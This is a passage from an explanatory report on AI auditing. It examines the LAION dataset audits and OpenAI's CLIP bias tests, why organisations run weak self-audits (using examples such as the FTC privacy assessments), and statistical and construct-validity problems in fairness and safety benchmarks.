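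LAION later lowered the cut-off without explaining why. When it released LAION-400M, it said it had chosen 0.3 after people judged how well the texts fitted the images. It said 0.28 or 0.29 had also seemed acceptable in many cases, but it preferred the conservative value. It then used 0.28 for the English pairs in LAION-5B. Birhane and colleagues found no clear reason for the change and suggested that LAION may have wanted to take the dataset past five billion pairs, but this is a guess. The change may have been harmless, since LAION had already found 0.28 acceptable in many cases and the cut-off concerns how well text matches image, not safety. But a lower cut-off lets in more poorly matched pairs, and without a recorded reason nobody can tell whether LAION looked at what it was adding.

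### The complaint about 10,000 images

Birhane and colleagues argue, roughly, that companies treat scale as a virtue when they train a model they can sell, but as an obstacle when they check the same model for racism, making do with a small sample despite their abundant resources. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs but looked for racial bias with only 10,000 images, or 0.0025% of the training set. The test only involved running the finished model, which takes far less computing than training. Birhane and colleagues base their warning about audit washing on this contrast between training and auditing. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) had made nearly the same argument in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, but there they mentioned only ethics washing.

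The factual premises are correct, and the difference in effort between training and testing is very large. CLIP processed 12.8 billion images during training, counting repeats. OpenAI calculated that this would take 405 years at one image per second. The face test would take less than three hours at the same speed. OpenAI clearly had the resources to do much more testing.

The percentage, however, has almost no bearing on how good the test was. When someone estimates a rate *p* from *n* randomly chosen cases, the standard error is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The population's size is not in this formula, and it matters only when the sample is a substantial share of the population. If the 10,000 faces were divided about evenly among the seven race categories, there were about 1,400 Black faces, and the formula gives a margin of about 1.9 percentage points around 14.4%, which matches the interval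 OpenAI published. The margin would have been the same if OpenAI had trained CLIP on only 4 million pairs, in which case the faces would have equalled 0.25% of the training set.

The comparison is also odd because the faces came from a separate collection, not the training set, and OpenAI used them to study the model's behaviour. Testing four million faces would have cut the margin of error to about a tenth of a percentage point, but it would still have shown that CLIP gives non-human labels to Black people far more often than to others.

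Two other complaints seem stronger. One is that OpenAI used only one collection of faces, FairFace, with one main set of labels, though its own experiment with the label "child" showed how much the labels matter. The critics rightly say that OpenAI could afford more computing, but it would have been better used to test many sets of labels, and photographs from the settings where people were likely to use CLIP, than to test more FairFace images.

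OpenAI described the image-text pairs it trained CLIP on as "unfiltered and uncurated" and blamed them for the model's social biases, but its bias analysis does not report how many pairs were racist, pornographic or illegal. Testing the model on faces cannot measure that, however large the sample.

### How many images it takes to find a rare harm

Small samples are a serious problem when the harm is rare. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that about 3,200 entries in LAION-5B, or about one in 1.8 million, linked to suspected images of child sexual abuse.

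Suppose an auditor drew entries from LAION-5B at random and could recognise every illegal image. If a fraction *p* of the entries is illegal, the chance that *n* random entries include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,200 illegal entries among 5.85 billion, a sample of 10,000 would miss all of them about 99.5% of the time. The auditor would need to sample about 5.5 million entries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

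Thiel's figure counted suspected images, and LAION later removed fewer links, 2,236. The conclusion changes little with that number. The sample of 10,000 would miss every one of them 99.6% of the time, and the auditor would need about 7.8 million entries.

The strength of the check still depends on the number of entries sampled, not on their share of the dataset. A dataset ten times as large with the same rate of illegal images would also require a sample of about 5.5 million entries. An auditor who found nothing in 10,000 entries could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 were illegal. In a dataset the size of LAION-5B, up to about 1.75 million images could still be illegal.

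OpenAI's face test did not need a large sample, because the error it measured was common. CLIP gave non-human labels to about one Black face in seven, which a few hundred faces would have been enough to reveal. Sample size matters more for LAION, where illegal images are much rarer. A random sample of 3,000 images, the size of LAION's NSFW test set, would almost certainly contain none, so good results on such a sample would not show whether a filter catches them.

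Random sampling is a poor way to look for this kind of material. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images already known to be illegal. An auditor with access to such a list can check every entry in the dataset against it without anyone viewing the images.

### What outsiders found in the captions

Birhane and colleagues did the first outside audit of LAION-400M soon after its release in 2021. LAION had said that less than 1% of the dataset was NSFW. The auditors typed ordinary words such as "Asian", "Latina" and "aunty" into LAION's search page and got back many pornographic images, including scenes of rape.

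They then searched the captions for three words and counted how many matching entries also had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or web address. They found such terms in 34% of 34,516 entries for "desi" (a word for people and things from South Asia), 28% of 37,769 for "Latina", and 16% of 16,766 for "nun". LAION had tagged 9,327 of the 11,782 "desi" entries with such terms as unlikely to be NSFW.

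If the auditors' filter also matched terms inside longer words, as their description suggests, it would have counted "photo" and "hotel" as "hot". The auditors acknowledge that serious filtering would need much more sophisticated techniques. Their counts do not contradict LAION's overall figure, because the suspicious entries for all three words total about 25,000, or 0.006% of the dataset. But the counts do suggest that explicit material was heavily concentrated around certain groups of women, which an average for the whole dataset would hide. Schuhmann and colleagues credited investigations of this kind with prompting better tagging in LAION-5B.

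In 2023 Birhane and colleagues turned to the captions as a subject in themselves, which LAION had not checked for hateful language. They took 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that made up LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, which gave them 3.2 million from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. They ran all 16 million through pysentimiento, an open-source program that scores a text from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. Their measure, the Hate Content Rate (HCR), is the percentage of captions that score above a threshold *t*:

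HCR(*t*) = 100 × (captions with a score above *t*) ÷ (captions sampled)

In the main comparison, a caption counted if any of its three scores exceeded 0.5. The rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M (95% confidence interval 0.292% to 0.304%) and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en (0.341% to 0.347%).

The authors summarise this as an increase of nearly 12%, measured from the top of the smaller dataset's interval (0.304) to the bottom of the larger one's (0.341). This is a cautious choice, since the central estimates would give about 15%.

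The absolute difference is 0.046 percentage points, or about one extra flagged caption in every 2,200. A person browsing the dataset would not notice it, but across 2.32 billion pairs it means about a million more flagged captions than the smaller dataset's rate would have produced, out of roughly 8 million in all.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The authors calculated a separate rate of hateful speech for each file, and the files from the larger dataset scored clearly higher on average. It is less certain what the difference measures. The authors used one program for all the scoring, and they know of no research on how well it handles different varieties of English. The program gave a hate score of 0.90 to a caption that read like a partisan headline about spending on illegal immigrants. People would disagree about whether that caption is hateful or ordinary politics.

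When the program flags only about 3 captions in 1,000, even a very low rate of false alarms could account for many of them. False alarms would largely cancel out in the comparison if they were equally common in both datasets, but they might not be if the larger dataset had a higher share of captions that confuse the program, such as news headlines. The authors encourage others to repeat the work with different programs. Having people check a sample of a few thousand flagged captions would also have helped.

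Even if the increase is uncertain, the audit revealed a gap in LAION's checks: its classifier looks only at images, so it cannot be expected to catch hateful text. Among pairs whose images the classifier rated as safe, 0.24% of the captions still scored above 0.5 for hate. The paper calls these trace amounts, but its figures imply that roughly two-thirds of the captions flagged as hateful would remain after a user removed every image LAION had tagged.

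### What outsiders found in the models

Birhane and colleagues compared three models with the same design, ViT-L/14, to see whether the larger dataset produced a more biased model. OpenAI had trained one on its closed data, and the other two were trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en respectively. They tested each model on 597 faces from the Chicago Face Database, a small collection of standardised portraits whose subjects had consented, been paid and stated their own race and gender. They reused OpenAI's seven offensive labels and added the label "human being".

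The model trained on LAION-400M labelled 14% of the Black men "criminal", and the one trained on the larger LAION-2B-en labelled 77.4%. OpenAI's own model labelled 20.4%. For Black women, the rate rose from 21.2% to 41.3% between the two LAION models. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, also rose by 1.5 percentage points, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen an improvement.

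The 2024 follow-up by Birhane and colleagues covered 14 models and complicated the picture. Three designs were available in versions trained on each dataset, and this is how often they labelled the Black men "criminal":

| Design | Parameters | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 89% | 49% |
| ViT-B/32 | 151 million | 99% | 80% |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 12% | 77% |

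The two smaller designs improved with more data, while the larger one became much worse. (The 12% differs slightly from the earlier paper's 14% because the follow-up averaged two versions of the model.) The abstract describes the rise for Black men in the larger design as 65%, but the rate rose by 65 percentage points, to about six times its earlier level.

The audit has other, more serious limits. Many of the 14 models are pairs of snapshots from the same training run, saved one pass through the data apart, so the audit covers at most nine separate runs. The finding that more data makes larger models worse rests on a single design. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that bias in CLIP models varies with how their developers configured the training, and Birhane and colleagues accept that details outside their control, such as batch size, probably influenced their results. LAION also loosened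 its filter between the two datasets, so they differed in more than size.

The choice of labels probably affected the results even more. OpenAI gave CLIP fourteen ordinary descriptions of people and seven offensive ones to choose from. The auditors gave it seven offensive labels and only one neutral one, a phrase people seldom use to caption a photograph. OpenAI's model chose an offensive label for somewhat under a fifth of the faces in OpenAI's test and nearly 87% in the auditors'. The faces differed too, but the labels seem likely to explain much of the gap.

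When the larger design was trained on the bigger dataset, the share of Black men it labelled "criminal" rose by about 65 points, to 77%, while the share it labelled "suspicious person" fell by about as much. The share it labelled "human being" hardly changed. The model trained on less data was therefore not much better, since it mostly gave these men a different insulting label. "Criminal" is arguably the worse of the two, but reporting that label alone makes the change look larger than it was.

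Birhane and colleagues acknowledge this fragility, writing that a different choice of labels or models could easily "favor another narrative". They also write that they followed the most standard procedure they could and still found it hard to avoid harmful results. This is reasonable support for the modest claim that models trained on these datasets readily associate Black and Latino men with crime. It is weaker support for the claim that larger datasets cause the problem, because results for the smaller designs moved in the opposite direction.

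### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took its datasets offline after Thiel's report, and in 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes the cleaning, which LAION did with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Center for Child Protection and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Without having to open the images, LAION compared its entries with more than 16 million hashes of known illegal images and web addresses, and removed 2,236 links.

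Comparing images with lists of known illegal images was a much better check than the filter based on CLIP embeddings. LAION might have done this before the first release, though it would have needed help from organisations that hold such lists. The method finds only images that someone has already identified. Removing the links does not affect copies that people had already downloaded, or models that had already learned from the images.

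LAION's original statement about illegal content gave users some reason to think that its filter worked on such images, but in 2022 LAION had no good evidence that it did. This comes closer to audit washing than anything in OpenAI's bias test. But the same passage warned that automated filters were far from perfect, and LAION withdrew the data once it learned of the problem, so carelessness seems a better explanation than an attempt to mislead.

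*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) connects the data with the models more directly than earlier work did. It labels the people who appear in the dataset and examines how bias in the data carries over to models. In the paper's example, CLIP would learn to associate women with negative sentiment from a dataset in which many images of women come with derogatory text. Such an audit can help explain why a model behaves as it does, which neither OpenAI's face test nor the test with the Chicago faces could do. But it requires access to the training data, and OpenAI never gave outside auditors access to the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the original CLIP.

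## Why organisations run audits that change nothing

OpenAI's test of CLIP on faces had no result that would have counted as a failure, so it could inform people but was unlikely to stop a release. Many organisations run checks like this, and most of the people involved probably mean well. Long before AI audits existed, sociologists and accounting scholars explained this pattern by arguing that an organisation can benefit from an inspection whatever the result. A simple model of incentives suggests when that benefit will lead to a weak audit.

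### Audits as ceremony

The oldest of these theories comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They observe that an organisation needs other people's confidence as well as a good product. People expect a proper organisation to have certain things, such as a safety department, and one that lacks them looks negligent. Organisations therefore adopt these structures whether or not they help. But general rules often suit local work badly, and following them closely would slow it down. Organisations can avoid this conflict by keeping the formal structure separate from the daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave goals vague and avoid inspecting too closely. If something goes wrong, they can still show that their procedures were prudent.

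A policy can fail because staff ignore it, or because following it, even carefully, does little to produce the intended outcome. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) takes this distinction from the organisation theorists Bromley and Powell. Engineers at the invented photo-booth company would be ignoring the policy if they skipped the audit to meet a launch date, and following it to no effect if they completed every document and then shipped the detector unchanged. Bromley and Powell expect the second kind of failure where outcomes are hard to measure, as they often are with fairness.

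Power (1999), in *The Audit Society* (first published in 1997), applied similar thinking to audits, which the book's subtitle calls "rituals of verification". In Power's account, people who no longer trust an organisation demand that somebody check it. Auditors can seldom observe the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling quality. Staff then spend time producing the records the examination needs. The report reassures people, though few of them could say what it established. If a scandal follows, they tend to blame that particular audit and ask for more auditing.

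Power (2019) argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that auditing does not inherently undermine value and may add to it.

The legal scholar Lauren Edelman studied how this kind of ceremony can acquire legal force. US law against job discrimination leaves employers much of the choice about how to comply, so they create grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. People inside the organisation start to treat these as signs of compliance. Eventually judges do too, and infer from the existence of a procedure that the employer did not discriminate. Edelman and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, tested this theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to these procedures and policies over the period, and were more likely to do so when the plaintiffs had little clout. A court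 or regulator that took the existence of a bias audit as evidence of fairness would be making the same inference about AI.

### The incentive argument

These theories explain why an organisation might want an audit regardless of its findings. They are less helpful for predicting which organisations will run weak ones. For that, critics of self-audits can use an argument with four premises:

1. The auditor shares the firm's interests, because a person on the payroll usually does better when products launch on time.
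2. The firm chooses the criterion, so it can pick one that it already meets.
3. Outsiders cannot tell a strong audit from a weak one, since they see a summary at most.
4. Strong and weak audits therefore earn the firm the same credit.

If all four are true, a firm that cares only about credit will choose the weak audit because it is cheaper. But none of them is true everywhere. Raji and colleagues concede the first for internal auditors, but employees also have consciences and professional reputations. The law sometimes sets the criterion, and a firm that publishes its data and methods makes its audit much easier to judge.

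Suppose, using invented numbers, that credit for an audit is worth 12 to a firm, and that a strong audit costs 10 and a weak one costs 1. If someone exposes a weak audit, which happens with probability *q*, the firm suffers a penalty *F* that includes any credit it loses. The strong audit is worth 12 − 10 = 2 to the firm, and the weak one is worth 12 − 1 − *qF* = 11 − *qF*. The strong audit is worth more only if *qF* exceeds 9. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty has to exceed 180, or 15 times the credit at stake.

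A firm may also want to know about its own faults. Let *V* be what it gains by learning of the faults that a strong audit finds and a weak one misses. The strong audit is then worth 2 + *V*, which is more than the weak one is worth if *qF* + *V* exceeds 9. Running no audit is worth 0. The table gives four cases, all with a 5% chance of exposure.

| Penalty *F* | Value of finding faults *V* | Strong audit | Weak audit | Firm's best choice |
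|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 2 | 9 | Weak audit |
| 200 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Strong audit |
| 40 | 8 | 10 | 9 | Strong audit |
| 240 | −3 | −1 | −1 | No audit |

In the last row, *V* is negative because a firm that knows about a fault might have to pay for repairs or face plaintiffs who use the finding in court. A strong audit is then worth less to the firm than no audit, so punishing weak audits more severely would only lead it to stop auditing.

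Making audits easier to judge might work better. If outsiders could recognise a weak audit and gave it credit worth only 2, the firm would gain at most 1 from it. The firm would then gain more from the strong audit, even without a penalty, provided that *V* was not negative.

The model is crude because it treats the firm as one person, when the manager who chooses a cheap audit may have left by the time anyone exposes it. But it still predicts that self-audits should work better where faults hurt the firm than where they hurt other people. A bank loses money when its fraud detector misses a fraud, so it has good reason to look for mistakes. If a tool for screening reports of child abuse leads the authorities to wrongly separate a family, the harm falls mainly on people who never chose the product and cannot take their business elsewhere.

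### Privacy assessments of Google and Facebook

The best-documented test of the premise about criteria comes from privacy regulation. In 2011 Google and Facebook each signed an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that required them to set up a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. David Vladeck, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure the companies kept the commitments in their privacy policies.

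The order for Google required an independent assessor, but Google hired the assessor itself. EY (2022), the accounting firm that assessed Google for the two years to April 2018, wrote that Google had retained it. This made the assessments second-party audits, so the assessors should have been somewhat more independent of the company's interests than its own employees.

The assessors nevertheless checked very little, according to *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018). Google's assessments covered seven points, such as whether Google had a written privacy programme, had employees working on it and adjusted it when the business changed. The assessor only had to find some evidence for each point, such as a published privacy policy. Both companies had chosen an attestation, a form of audit in which the assessor starts from statements made by the company's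 managers. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certificate to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar and the certifier confirms that the company cleared it.

Facebook's managers also wrote the criteria for their own programme. Documents published by EPIC (2018), a privacy group, describe nine assertions supported by 61 controls. One control required makers of phones and other devices to go through a certification process before they could access users' data. In 2013 the assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), warned that Facebook had little evidence that it checked what the manufacturers told it. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) recounts that Facebook then replaced the control with one that required manufacturers to agree to its data-use policy. PwC tested the new control and listed no exceptions.

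Journalists exposed problems that the assessments had not prompted the FTC to act on. In 2012 PwC reported that Google had implemented and was maintaining a comprehensive privacy programme. Less than a year after Google signed its agreement, the FTC sued the company for breaking it, because The Wall Street Journal had reported that Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. Press reports about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data, also prompted the FTC to investigate Facebook again.

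Chris Hoofnagle, a law scholar at Berkeley, found in a 2016 study that one Google assessment suggested perfect compliance while courts were ruling against the company. Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments* reproduces the study's abstract. Hoofnagle argues that policymakers mistake assessments for formal audits, which allows both the FTC and the companies to promote them as effective. The FTC therefore earned credit from the assessments too, which gave it less reason to ask how strong they were. Hoofnagle also thinks fines would have to reach nine figures to change the behaviour of dominant platforms, and cites a French fine against Google of €150,000. In the terms of the illustration, *F* was far too small. In 2019, however, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion.

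The assessors may have done more than Gray could see, because the public versions of their reports are heavily redacted. PwC's 2013 warning, which the FTC received, was correct and useful. But their method is clearly weak, because an assessor can confirm that a company has a strong password policy just by reading it, whereas an auditor, in another example that Gray quotes, would try to set up an account with a weak password. Vladeck told MLex that, knowing what the agency knows now, "we probably would write them differently".

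### What ethics staff describe

The privacy assessments show what happens when a company sets its own criterion, but not how the company makes decisions internally. The main evidence on that comes from interviews. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. These staff generally found their colleagues agreeable and willing to help, but had trouble getting their recommendations adopted.

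The interviewees blamed how their companies organised work more than anyone's bad faith. Product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. Companies rewarded teams for improving measures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff could rarely express their results in those terms. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. When another interviewee recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. The audit procedure by Raji and colleagues doesn't give one either.

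A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said fairness issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics, however, had criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

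This looks more like decoupling than deceit, and Ali and colleagues also consider "ethics washing" too simple an explanation. Some staff did get products changed, usually by persuading people one at a time. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another had worked on a team that tried to prove that harmful content would cost the company more than slowing its spread would, but never saw strong enough evidence. Both experiences fit the prediction that companies more readily correct faults that hurt them.

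The sample has limits. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. The people who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the most frustrated may have been unable to talk.

Newer studies have broadly similar findings. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a project to improve one technology organisation's templates, checklists and audit processes. After sitting in on the organisation's meetings, the researchers concluded that practitioners' resistance to using such tools at all was the more pressing problem, so better paperwork would probably have achieved little there.

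Senior managers seem to influence whether companies adopt responsible AI practices. In a survey of product managers working with generative AI, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) finds that the odds of adoption were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high, depending on the practice, when leaders were committed. This is a correlation, and companies that already value responsible AI may be more likely both to appoint committed leaders and to adopt the practices.

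*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. More than 120 of these mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners often feared that their processes were becoming "check-the-box" exercises because they lacked time and staff. Some also misused the tools they had. One study in the review found people running every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picking some to justify the model, in effect choosing the criterion after seeing the result.

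But the review also contains good evidence against a purely cynical view. Studies since 2023 report more specialist jobs, more established fairness testing and growing use of internal audits. Some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation. Ali and colleagues did their fieldwork around 2022, so some of their findings may be out of date.

The effect of the new activity is hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan would also expect organisations under public pressure to create more posts and procedures, whether or not their products improved. Most of the studies rely on interviews, and only three report observing people at work through contextual inquiry, so they are better evidence of what practitioners believe than of whether AI systems became fairer. The 120 papers also cannot be used to estimate how common the activity is among companies, because several may describe the same few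 firms.

The review offers some further support for the prediction about who bears the harm. Teams got more backing for explaining their models' decisions once customers asked for explanations. Practitioners also won support by pointing to the risk of breaking regulations, which makes harm to others a problem for the company too.

### What auditors report

*Who Audits the Auditors?* examines the question from the auditors' side. It lists 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing, and draws on interviews with ten leaders in the field and 152 survey responses. Of the survey respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit of an AI system. The respondents included first-, second- and third-party auditors, so most of the results are not about self-audits alone.

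The best-known result is that 80% of the auditors had recommended changes that nobody implemented, but a single rejected suggestion is enough to put an auditor in that group, and some suggestions deserve rejection. The auditors' answers about what they lacked are more informative. Of 43 auditors, 28 lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to deal with problems within a set time, and 23 lacked the power to require changes before deployment. Without a commitment to deal with problems, an organisation can accept an audit knowing that it need not act on the result.

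The survey also suggests that outsiders may struggle to tell strong audits from weak ones. Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, which makes audits difficult to compare. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing more.

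However, specialists seem to reward openness. When the survey asked respondents to name the best auditors, everyone named by more than one person had published at least one audit. This counts against the premise that strong and weak audits earn the same credit, at least among experts. A customer who reads only that a product "has been audited" may be less able to tell them apart.

Several interviewees described firms for which *V* appears to be negative, which supports the row of the table in which a firm does best by not looking for problems. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing company Parity, said that many legal teams believed they had some protection as long as they did not know how much their models discriminated. An internal audit lead at a social media company said that companies do not want to investigate their data because they expect to find a problem and then have to fix it. Meredith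 Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that lawyers would block internal audits to keep "plausible deniability".

These findings date from 2022, and most respondents were in the United States. Auditors also have an interest in saying that organisations should listen to them more. Even so, their account matches that of the ethics staff, who had different jobs and answered different questions.

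### Internal audits in aviation and pharmaceuticals

Defenders of self-audits can point out, as Raji and colleagues do, that internal audits have helped to control risk in aviation and pharmaceuticals. This suggests that an audit can be useful even when the auditor shares the employer's interests.

The explanation is probably the required checks that surround the audits, which Raji and colleagues mention only in general terms. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and publishes its findings. A drug company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Once the medicine is on sale, the company must report serious side effects, and FDA inspectors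 can visit its factories.

In these industries the regulator sets many of the criteria, and outsiders have a fair chance of discovering a poor internal audit. A crash or a contaminated batch also does the manufacturer great harm, so *V* is high as well. The FDA reduces the fear of liability with a policy that its staff generally do not ask to see a company's internal quality audits on routine inspections, so that the company can be candid in them.

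Certification can fail when a regulator delegates the work to the company it oversees. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The reply therefore supports internal audits only under similar conditions. In the 2022 survey, 75% of respondents described regulation of AI audits as "not or barely present". The law has developed since then, and Deng and colleagues report that practitioners use both existing and expected rules to win resources. But many faults in AI systems are much harder to notice than a plane crash. A rejected job applicant seldom learns that a model scored their interview unfairly, so they are unlikely to complain, and the company may never hear of the fault unless its own auditors look for it.

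## What a test must measure before it can support a claim

An audit team can look hard for faults and still learn little if its test measures the wrong thing, or the right thing too roughly. Nobody can directly observe whether a model is fair or safe, so an auditor has to choose something countable to represent that quality, count it in a limited number of cases, and infer from the count whether the claim is true.

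### From a claim to a number

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes its measurement vocabulary from the social sciences. A *construct* is a quality that cannot be observed directly, and an *operationalisation* is the procedure that produces a number for it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which that number measures the construct.

The invented photo-booth company, for example, had to make four assumptions to claim that its smile detector works about equally well for adults of all ages. It assumed that the thousand test faces resemble its customers, that the labels correctly record who was smiling, that missed smiles are the errors customers care about, and that a gap of up to five points counts as "about equal". If any of these assumptions is wrong, the claim can be false even if every calculation is correct.

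Jacobs and Wallach discuss a case from US health care that Obermeyer and colleagues investigated. Hospitals use models to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care. The construct is a patient's need for care, but many of the models predict the patient's future costs instead. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. An auditor who checked only how accurately the model predicted costs could easily have missed the problem.

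Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity, and several of them would have exposed this fault. To check content validity, an auditor asks whether the measure covers the construct and nothing else. Cost fails because it also depends on access to care. To check discriminant validity, the auditor asks whether the measure tracks something other than the construct, which here was race. To check predictive validity, the auditor asks whether the measure predicts related facts that were not built into it. Here it did not fully predict health, since Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health.

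A measure also needs to be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness and 96 the following year, and such a large change in effectiveness is hard to believe of a teacher with more than 26 years' experience. But reliability isn't enough, since a hospital can measure costs very reliably and still misjudge need.

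### What benchmark designers define and test

Much of the evidence about language models comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark designers deal with validity in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers presented at six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtered them using keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review the papers that remained. This left 445 papers that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

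Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. So only about 41% of the papers had a definition most researchers would accept. About half the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which may be better or worse. Still, disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16.0%.

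A benchmark can be valid for one claim and not for another. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They are less sure of its validity when people cite the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning".

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% measure safety only by pass-or-fail rates, ignoring how severe each failure is. On such a test, a model that uses a rude word once scores the same as one that explains how to make a nerve agent once.

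### When a difference between two models is noise

Suppose two models answer the same 500 safety questions. Model A answers 430 acceptably (86%) and model B answers 415 (83%), and the developer of A announces that its model is safer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the tester could have asked. Another 500 questions would have given somewhat different scores, and the standard error estimates how much scores vary from one sample to the next.

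The formula used for OpenAI's face test, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives standard errors of 1.55 percentage points for A and 1.68 for B when *n* is 500 questions. The standard error of the difference is √(1.55² + 1.68²) = 2.29 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point difference is 3 ± 1.96 × 2.29, or from −1.5 to 7.5 points. The interval includes zero, so these totals don't show that A is safer.

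When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which is more precise. If *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one model succeeds and *D* is the difference in scores, the standard error of *D* is about √((*d* − *D*²)/*n*). The table shows two ways the models could have reached the same totals.

| | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
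|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models often differ | 45 questions | 30 questions | 1.73 points | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| Models seldom differ | 25 questions | 10 questions | 1.18 points | 0.7 to 5.3 |

The lead could be noise in the first case, but probably isn't in the second. A reader who sees only "86% against 83%" can't tell which case applies, which is a good reason to publish the results for each question. If the models differ as often as in the first case, Miller's sample-size formula suggests that a test needs about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference.

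The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Testers often write one question and then vary it, for example by changing a person's name. If 500 questions consist of 50 originals in ten versions each, and a model always treats the ten versions alike, the test is only as informative as 50 questions. The margin of error around A's score would then grow from 3 points to nearly 10. On one real reading test, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error.

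A wide interval does not support a claim of equality either. This matters for fairness audits, where a company usually hopes to find no difference between groups and can make a statistically significant result less likely by testing fewer people. To claim that two groups fare equally well to within five points, an auditor should show that the whole interval lies within five points of zero. An interval from −0.4 to 6.4 would fail because it extends past five, even though it includes zero.

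Error bars show only how much a test score might vary by chance with the choice of questions. They don't show whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, an estimate of a patient's healthcare costs can be precise without measuring how much care the patient needs.

### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

Fairness has several meanings that can conflict. When ProPublica reported that Northpointe's score wrongly flagged black defendants more often, the company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Both findings can be true, as these invented numbers show:

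| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 150 | 90 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 70% | 70% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 30% | 13% |

The score is equally trustworthy for both groups by the first percentage, but more than twice as harsh on innocent members of group 1 by the second. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both standards. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes are about values, and that people should debate them as such instead of hiding them in the mathematics.

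An auditor who chooses the metric after seeing the results, rather than beforehand, can make an unfair model more likely to pass. Suppose such a model has a 30% chance of passing any one fairness metric by luck. If the auditor calculates five metrics and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. With ten metrics, it rises to 97%. These figures assume that the metrics are independent, but metrics calculated from the same data usually overlap, so the true figures would be lower, though still above 30%.

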